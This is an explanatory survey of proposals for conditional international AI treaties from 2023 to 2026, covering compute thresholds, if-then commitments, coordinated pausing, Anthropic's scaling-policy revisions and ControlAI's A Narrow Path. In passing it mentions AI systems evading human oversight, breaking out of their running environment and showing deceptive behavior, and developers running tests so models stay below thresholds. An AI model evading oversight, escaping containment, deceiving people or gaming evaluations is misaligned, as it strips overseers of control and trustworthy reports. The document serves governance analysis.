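# Proposals for conditional international AI treaties, 2023–2026

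## What makes an AI treaty proposal conditional

A conditional AI treaty is an agreement between states in which some obligations start or end when a stated condition is met. The condition might be a capability test result, an amount of computation, a finding by inspectors, or AI systems taking over AI research. Since 2023, academics, campaign groups, think tanks and employees of AI companies have published proposals for such agreements. None of the proposals binds a state, although some borrow from rules already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act.

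A *trigger* is the event, measurement or official finding that brings an obligation into force. The *activated obligation* is what the parties must then do. Suppose two countries agree to act if their AI testing bodies both find that a model can do nine-tenths of an AI research team's work without help. Within 30 days of that finding, each government must stop the training of more capable models on its territory and admit the other's inspectors. The joint finding is the trigger, and stopping the training and admitting inspectors is the activated obligation. Until the finding, companies in both countries carry on as before. Because the treaty binds governments, each government must then make its companies stop.

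The testing bodies in the example correspond to AI safety institutes (AISIs), government bodies that test advanced AI models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) records that Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set them up. Some have since changed their names. The invented clause does not settle what happens if the two institutes disagree or when training may resume. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

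### Three forms of condition

The clause above is a *dormant duty*, which takes effect only when the trigger occurs. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a November 2024 article from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, describes a treaty with this kind of duty. The treaty's signatories would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control, and until then AI development could continue. An *if-then commitment* works the same way. It is a promise of the form "if an AI system shows capability X, we will do Y, and stop if we cannot". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help from it. Under a dormant duty, somebody still has to keep testing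 models from the first day to see whether the trigger has occurred.

A *standing rule* applies from the start to everything above a set threshold, whether or not anything alarming has happened. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A threshold measured in training operations is called a *compute threshold*.

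The third arrangement is a *prohibition that lasts until a condition holds*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a halt until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which loosens a limit on AI development, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement.

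A *red line*, by contrast, is a use or behaviour of AI that the parties prohibit in all circumstances, with no trigger or exit. The literature uses the term inconsistently. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) uses "red-line capabilities" for the capabilities that trigger an if-then commitment.

The choice between a dormant duty and a prohibition that awaits proof of safety matters most when the evidence is unclear, because training continues under the first and remains stopped under the second. The evidence is likely to be unclear most of the time. Bengio and colleagues point out that capability tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. Two treaties could therefore rely on the same institutes and tests and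 have opposite effects for years.

Real drafts combine these forms. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a standing rule above one compute threshold and a ban above a higher one. An agency may lift the ban on compelling evidence of safety.

### Why so many triggers count computation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

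*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week (604,800 seconds). Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly a thousand such chips running for a year. Chips rarely reach full speed in practice, so a real run would need more. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth as high, would allow only about a hundred of these chips for the year.

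Treaty proposals use the number of training operations as an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. They rely on *scaling laws*, the observed regularity that a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Compute is also more practical to write into law than capability. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and a firm that rents out chips can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Capability tests cannot begin until at least part of the training that a treaty might be meant to prevent has happened.

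Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk a treaty is meant to address. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for this reason. Heim and Koessler would use it only as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look, and would base decisions about safeguards mostly on more precise measures such as capability evaluations.

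The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. If that pace held for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what had taken about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Finke notes that a fixed ceiling on compute does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models beneath it.

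A more recent difficulty is *inference compute*, the computation a model uses when it runs. Letting a model reason at length, or make many attempts and keep the best, can raise its performance without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that scores on capability tests also depend on how much computation the testers allow, and recommends reporting capability over a range of compute budgets instead of as one number. A treaty triggered by a test score would therefore have to specify the compute budget as well as the score.

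A training compute threshold still seems to track capability to some extent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best performance models reach after later tuning still rises consistently with the compute used in their main training run. The fitted results come partly from models on a public leaderboard, so they are weaker evidence about systems that use a lot of compute for inference.

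According to Ansari, the EU threshold is in force, but the United States has revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither the EU law nor the US order imposed any duty based on inference compute.

### Automated research and superintelligence

Other triggers concern what AI does inside the companies that build it. *Automated AI research* means AI systems designing, building and testing other AI systems. This research can be automated to different degrees. Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, while people still made most of the decisions about which problems to pursue and which results to trust.

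*Recursive self-improvement* is a feedback process in which AI helps to build its more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic uses the term only for a system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* uses a slightly lower bar, building successors "with little human input". If any substantial help from AI counts, the process has already begun. A treaty that used the term as a trigger without specifying which meaning applied would invite a dispute over whether the trigger had been met, just when the parties needed to act.

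Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The stage before it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at roughly human level across such tasks. Scher and colleagues fear that once AI systems conduct AI research themselves, they could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. This is a reason to put a treaty's trigger at the automation of research or earlier, because a duty to stop that began only once superintelligence existed would come too late to prevent it.

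Some authors favor *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting the rate at which AI capabilities advance without stopping development. In a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, which Anthropic's Jack Clark reprinted in full, specifically concerns the pace of "automated AI development".

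### Why authors chose conditions

Treaty drafts began to appear in 2023 because ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had made advanced AI a political subject. Governments responded with summits, institutes and new laws. Many of the international initiatives, though, were voluntary commitments or broad principles, and many researchers thought this too little for a technology that its own makers said carried a risk of human extinction. Hundreds of public figures signed a statement in 2023 that ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But in November 2023 Miotti wrote that few people had yet tried to draft a treaty.

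The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a treaty for an immediate global pause, but people disagree about how large the danger is and when it will come. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The article concedes that many people find a pause politically unpalatable while AGI may be far off and existing AI does a lot of good. It also says that a single breakthrough could bring AGI within a few months' training time, leaving too little time to negotiate a treaty from scratch, so the rules have to exist beforehand.

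A conditional duty lets people who disagree about when a dangerous AI capability will arrive sign the same text for different reasons. As the Carnegie Endowment paper explains, those who expect the capability soon can expect real safeguards soon, and those who expect it late or never can expect the treaty to require little more than testing. They need to agree only on how to respond if a certain situation arises. Bengio and colleagues make a similar case for policies that take effect automatically at capability milestones, with requirements that tighten if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows.

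Conditions can also help rivals who do not trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, two players would both gain from mutual restraint, but each does better by pressing on while the other holds back. An unconditional promise to hold back lets the other player exploit it. A promise to cooperate if the other does removes that option, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that it is enough to overcome the dilemma. The condition is the other party's conduct, regardless of AI's capabilities at the time. Anthropic takes a position of this form, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. That position depends on being able to verify what other developers do, and the company observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

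A government that signed this compromise because it thought the trigger was remote will have strong reason to contest a finding that the trigger has been met, and by then the other side may have little time to argue. One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's article objected that the plan amounted to racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that governments might prefer smaller steps that keep a later shutdown possible, but advises against them because, in its view, the situation is already out of hand. Whether to wait for a trigger thus depends partly on how much warning one expects it to give, which is disputed.

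### Timeline of the proposals

- November 2023: the draft treaty for a global compute cap, by Miotti
- May 2024: *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and colleagues
- September 2024: *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, from the Carnegie Endowment
- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI
- November 2024: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from the Existential Risk Observatory
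- March 2025: the full paper on that treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues
- September 2025: the Global Call for AI Red Lines
- November 2025: MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues
- 4 June 2026: *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic
- July 2026: *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Finke
- 9 July 2026: Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, previewed in Axios' *First look* (2026)
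- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, from employees of AI companies

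## If-then commitments carried from companies to states

If-then commitments began as company policy. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the idea of "responsible scaling policies", and that September Anthropic became the first company to publish one. Karnofsky wrote the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper to explain the method to regulators as well as companies. He discloses in it that he is married to Anthropic's president.

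### How a commitment works, step by step

Karnofsky works through the example of chemical and biological weapons in detail. The developer first names a *tripwire*, the capability that triggers the rest of the commitment. Here, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

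The developer then needs a test. Ideally, testers would give the model to one group of such people, withhold it from another and compare how many succeed, but that would mean letting participants release real weapons. Testers instead set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, or quiz the model on chemistry and biology. Most tests in 2024 were quizzes. A quiz is informative mainly when the model does badly, because a model that knows too little is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a good score doesn't show that the model could replace one. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

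The commitment also specifies the safeguards in advance. The model must reliably withhold the advice even from determined users, and outside experts can check this by trying to break its defenses. The developer must store the model's weights (its parameters) so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

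*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might warrant if-then commitments. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to restrain companies for long. He wrote that early ones could include an escape clause releasing a company if a rival that had made no such commitment was close to building more capable models. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

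Bengio and colleagues also treated company promises as a stopgap. They asked the major companies to specify the measures they would take if they found red-line capabilities in their systems, and to accept independent scrutiny of those plans. Regulators would then use the best plans to help write standards for everyone. For exceptionally capable systems, they said governments should be ready to license development, or to halt development and deployment until adequate protections exist. Developers would bear the burden of proof and would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system will stay within acceptable limits. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for national institutions able to support international agreements, but it does not draft an agreement.

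### One failed test, many paused developers

A single company's commitment leaves its competitors free to build the same capability. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a five-step scheme to stop them together:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and stops publishing related research.
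3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and research.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when it meets a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, one company's failed test would require all of the companies to pause, much as a treaty would bind all its parties. Although 93% of the 51 experts in a survey they cite thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, Alaga and Schuett leave open how bad a result must be to count as a failure and which models count as similar to the one that failed.

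They describe four versions of the scheme, which give control of the pause to different people.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | Other developers, through contractual penalties | Developers together |
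| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both effective and achievable. However, companies might not want to give one auditor so much power, and a company bound only by contract could pay the penalty and carry on. Competition law is another obstacle. According to Lawfare, a court that regarded a coordinated pause as a restriction on output would treat it as automatically illegal, although the risk depends on how the pause is designed. Imposing the pause by law would presumably remove this problem, which is one practical reason to involve states.

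### What companies and ministers promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, according to the UK government, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a later total of 20 signatories.

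The commitments follow Karnofsky's pattern, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them. Governments have only an advisory role, as one of the "trusted actors" whose input companies should seek. But the text asks companies to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined, so the companies' frameworks could incorporate a common threshold if states ever agreed on one.

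On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples included evading human oversight and helping non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

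The ministers had promised to look for a trigger, but they did not set one or commit to stopping a company whose model reached it. Progress since then has been modest. The Paris Call, which six countries signed in November 2026, still sets no common risk limits.

### What changes when a state makes the promise

Under a voluntary framework, the same company may test a model, judge the result and bear the cost of a pause. A treaty has to separate these roles, because rival governments have little reason to trust each other's reports about their own companies.

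Testing is hard to hand over to outside auditors. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to make developers give these auditors deep access to their models from the start of development. Under a treaty, the auditors could work for a national safety institute or an international body. But a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. The Carnegie Endowment paper stresses that testers need skill and time to get the best performance out of a model, and Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may, deliberately or not, run tests in ways that keep their models below the threshold. A government could do the same to protect a company.

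Other states would therefore need to see how the testers had worked, and perhaps repeat the test, instead of just receiving a score. That could expose trade secrets or the model itself to a rival. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future research how an international authority could check that states carry out the evaluations a treaty requires. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the participating governments said that their cooperation might include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, but the statement does not oblige them to share results.

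Someone must also decide when the condition has been met. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which takes its if-then structure from the Science paper, gives this decision to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries. One reader objected that the institutes would still have to work out the crucial details. The objection has merit because the institutes would be deciding when to stop an industry, and experts have not agreed on a threshold.

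*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that policymakers and experts mark out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Once the line was precise enough, developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross it. The article concedes that developers of many current language models probably cannot do this. A strict version of the rule could therefore stop much of the industry as soon as it took effect.

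Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a less drastic design, in which third parties would decide which developers had to submit safety arguments and whether those arguments were good enough. If national regulators filled this role, countries would harmonize their rules, including the standard of evidence, so that companies could not benefit from the most lenient regulator. National regulators would still judge the arguments, so the design would work only if each country trusted the others' regulators to apply the shared standard honestly.

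Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A state in the same position would have the same motive, probably a stronger one. If any party could declare alone that the trigger had been met, a state that was behind could raise a false alarm. Requiring a unanimous decision would prevent this, but it would also let the leading state block a valid declaration.

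Even an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a narrowly avoided crisis might not lead states to cooperate unless they could check one another's compliance, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could each tell whether the other was following a bilateral agreement. It focuses on hidden violations and does not address enforcement.

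States differ most clearly from companies in how their commitments can be enforced. A regulator can fine a company, but no regulator has comparable power over the United States or China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement under which states would build checking devices into many of their data-center AI chips. In the simpler version, the devices would show whether a state was complying but could not make it comply. A state that broke the rules would expect the others to retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. That threat might deter a flagrant breach, but it is poorly suited to a small one, such as a late test report, because punishing it would endanger the whole agreement. The more ambitious version would create international rules for the hardware to enforce.

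### The pause clause that Anthropic dropped

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that Anthropic and 11 other companies had adopted safety frameworks by early 2026. California, New York and the EU had drawn on these frameworks to write rules that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its own framework and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time in 2025, led the rewrite.

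Anthropic's old commitment to pause had always allowed exceptions, though many people had understood it as binding. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

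One reason for the change was that the test results were unclear, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution and supported a large laboratory trial. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. More powerful models became available before such studies were finished.

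Evidence this unclear would probably not have triggered a dormant treaty duty. A rule requiring developers to show that the risk was low would have applied from May 2025, and might have stopped work on a model that later proved harmless.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since the finding would lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this perverse incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. It is a good reason for a treaty to let someone who would not bear those consequences decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

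Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some safeguards were also more than any company could provide. The research organization RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

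The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises a delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. A treaty that bound all the leading developers could bring about the second situation, so the competition argument supports a verifiable agreement between states.

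TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by making the change, and that some now considered such promises by AI companies worthless. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that the aim had always been to influence regulation and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance they preferred candor to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

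The commenter identifies a real advantage of treaties, which is that a state cannot normally rewrite one alone, although it may be able to withdraw. Domestic law can also limit a company's freedom to revise its promises, but existing rules leave companies a good deal of discretion. Another commenter noted that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a developer to proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer makes that determination with a method much like the one in its own framework.

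Fixed wording also has drawbacks, as Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated AI research illustrate. In early 2025 the company had separate thresholds for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job and for one that dramatically sped up AI progress. It merged them in February 2026, then revised the result in April and again in July. The July threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the rate requires more than doubling a year's growth in effective scale. If a normal year triples both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, effective scale grows ninefold, and a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

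Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but doing so does not by itself require a pause. Parties to a treaty would have to negotiate any revision to such a threshold, possibly while one of them was close to reaching it. Letting developers adjust their own triggers as they go could make revision too easy. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that people in 2020 would have set for a pause, such as deceptive behavior, and that companies should now act as though they had promised to pause under those conditions.

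Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. It reports that this mostly did not happen, because the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong public case and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A treaty that only required states to meet and consider their response once a model reached the trigger would likewise depend on that event persuading them to act.

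## ControlAI's A Narrow Path and its ban on AI that improves AI

ControlAI, the nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, wants governments to act without waiting for such an event, and most obligations in its plans would take effect on the first day. The main condition applies to lifting the limits, which governments would do only once people knew how to control the systems in question.

### The 2023 draft treaty

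Miotti wrote the November 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap with Akash Wasil, a colleague at ControlAI. Its full title is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, and it sorts AI systems into three bands by the computation that went into developing them:

- Up to 10²¹ FLOP, the *Danger Threshold*, the compute rules ask nothing of developers, though any state may regulate them anyway.
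- Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system has to show that they are following the required safeguards. The draft's examples include information security, numerical risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the *Moratorium Threshold*, governments must ban development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, by armed forces as well as civilians.

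These limits are low. A single A100 chip at full speed would reach the Danger Threshold in 37 days. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, was already at roughly twenty times the Moratorium Threshold when Miotti and Wasil chose it. Because the ban covers possession and use, a state that ratified the treaty would have had to withdraw GPT-4 as well as stop its successors.

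The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, even when developed below the compute limit. But it defines human-level AI only as human-level performance across a wide variety of intellectual tasks and provides no test for it, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a given model qualified.

The parties would meet in Geneva a year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the thresholds. Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous systems to need less computation as algorithms improved. At the rate Bengio and colleagues estimate, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 6 × 10²² within three years to hold capability steady. The draft gives an international agency the power to adjust the thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. The draft also has no voting rule for the yearly conference,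 so a reluctant state could probably keep the ceiling from being lowered in the treaty's first years.

The same agency could lift the Moratorium Threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The separate ban on human-level AI has no such provision, so the parties would presumably have to amend the treaty before anyone could act on the evidence. The draft also mistakenly defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training in shorter number formats. Read literally, the cap would exclude most of the arithmetic it is meant to count.

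The remaining articles deal mainly with monitoring and emergencies. States would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, protect whistleblowers, and regularly test their ability to halt a training run at the threshold or cut off access to a dangerous model. They would report suspected builders of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council. The treaty would enter into force after two ratifications, even if neither country had any advanced AI developers. A state could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests.

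*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) paired the compute cap with a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), meant to put advanced AI under democratic oversight. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to do the most advanced AI work, and its member states would jointly support it and ban such work everywhere else. The agency in the draft treaty would have part of this role, because it would study very powerful AI systems as well as enforce the cap. This gives it a conflict of interest, since it would both decide whether building these systems is safe and be the body allowed to build them. Anthropic's old policy had much the same conflict, but in the opposite direction.

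Miotti and Wasil's draft defines "algorithmic improvement", but none of its articles restricts it. Researchers, human or AI, could keep finding ways to get more capability from the compute allowed under the cap, and the yearly conference would have to keep up with them. A Narrow Path, ControlAI's next plan, restricts some of that research directly.

### Three phases

ControlAI's staff published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. They took the risk of extinction from AI as given and proposed three phases meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years: Safety (Phase 0), Stability (Phase 1) and Flourishing (Phase 2).

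For Phase 0, A Narrow Path proposes that countries immediately adopt laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Each country would pass the laws and set up a regulator, and a treaty would commit countries to the same rules.

| Phase 0 measure | What it requires | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody develops it | At once |
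| Containment | No AI that can break out of the environment it runs in | At once |
| Ban on AI improving AI | No use of AI to make other AI more capable | At once |
| Safety case | The developer justifies the system's safety | Before each deployment |
| Licensing | The developer gets a license and accepts limits on the model | When a project passes a compute threshold |
| Cloud and chip controls | Cloud firms identify customers and can shut models down; chips carry built-in checks | Identification at once; shutdown in an emergency |

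The three bans at the top of the table have no trigger. Licensing is a standing rule like those the EU already has, though much stricter, and the safety case is similar to what Bengio and colleagues proposed. The national regulators are meant to be independent of politicians. They could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a license, have a team fired, prosecute individuals and, in the extreme case, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

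In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said the plan does not rely on compute thresholds alone because compute is too imperfect a proxy. He called twenty years a "forcing function" that made the authors check whether their measures together would hold that long. He thought governments and scientists might need less time, but that planners usually underestimate how long agreement takes.

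The 20 years in Phase 0 is a planning target, not an expiry date. Miotti told the interviewer that humanity should not develop superintelligence until it knew how to control it. That makes the Phase 0 prohibition conditional, but he gave no test for whether the condition had been met and named nobody to apply one.

Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep the national bans from collapsing if countries compete or a rogue state or group tries to build superintelligence. It includes GUARD, a joint international research project that resembles MAGIC. One early reader described the plan as an AI version of the Manhattan Project, focused on long-term stability and with a ban on competitors.

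The main goal of Phase 2 is a science that can measure intelligence and predict what a system will be able to do before anyone builds it. Miotti compared the present situation with the study of heat before there was a proper measure of temperature. Even with scaling laws, developers can't say in advance that a model will code or persuade at a particular human level. With better measurement and engineering, people could build "transformative AI" that they control, which in Miotti's account still stops short of superintelligence. A test for loosening the Phase 0 limits would probably have to come out of this science, which doesn't exist yet, and nobody can say whether 20 years is enough to create it.

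### What the ban on AI improving AI covers

ControlAI and the first readers of *A Narrow Path* discussed its ban in the short form "No AIs improving other AIs". Taken alone, those words would cover a lot of harmless software, depending on what counts as an AI. *A Narrow Path* limits the ban with the term *found system*, meaning an AI found by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. A language model is a found system because training sets its parameters, but a spreadsheet or a chess program with hand-written rules is not.

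One reader asked whether this would still cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, and called the ban fairly onerous if so. It does cover ChatGPT, but the ban applies only to using such systems to improve AI. This is presumably what the authors meant when they replied that it touched only a very small subset of AI activities. A hospital could use ChatGPT to summarize records and a bank could use it to write software, but an AI company could not use it to build a better ChatGPT.

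On a plain reading, the ban would stop AI companies from having their models write training code, propose new designs, run experiments on other models, or produce and select training data for the next model. People could still do all of this themselves or with automated tools they had written by hand. Because the ban depends on the kind of program used, it doesn't always reflect how fast or automatic the improvement is. For example, a conventional search program could lawfully try ten thousand combinations of training settings overnight and keep the best, but a language model that suggested one better setting would break the rule.

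In 2024 a group of international scientists suggested a narrower rule than ControlAI's, a red line under which no AI could improve itself or other AIs "without explicit human approval and assistance" (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). That wording allows AI to help with AI research as long as people stay involved, an exception that ControlAI's ban lacks.

Two cases show where the difference matters.

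Suppose an engineer asks a language model to speed up the program that feeds data into the next model's training run. She reads, tests and approves the changes, and training finishes 5% sooner. The ban's wording covers this, because one found system has helped to improve another. ControlAI might reply that the engineer made the improvement and the model was her tool, but that would also protect an engineer who approves a thousand changes a day without reading them, and the ban would then hardly slow anything down. To separate the two cases, a regulator would have to decide how much of the work a person must do, which the definition of a found system doesn't specify. The scientists' wording allows the first engineer's work but leaves the same uncertainty about the second's.

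A developer might use last year's model to grade a new model's answers during training, rewarding the new model for refusing to help with weapons. Companies already train models with feedback from other AIs. This case fits the ban better than the engineer's does, because the grader changes the new model's behavior continually and no person looks at each grade. Yet the purpose is to make the model safer. If the ban allowed the practice for that reason, a developer could use an almost identical arrangement to reward better mathematics or coding, and an inspector would have to find out exactly what the grader was rewarding. If the ban didn't allow it, people would have to do the grading, which would be slower and more expensive, and some safety training would suffer. Read literally, the ban makes the practice illegal, and a strict rule probably has to accept those drawbacks.

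### Why ban the method as well as the result

Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* would already make superintelligence illegal, so the need for a separate ban on AI that improves AI isn't obvious. One critic who otherwise liked much of the plan thought this ban was unnecessary. The critic argued that it addressed few dangers that the other conditions missed, and that it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The critic preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other conditions and relied more on reacting to danger as it appeared.

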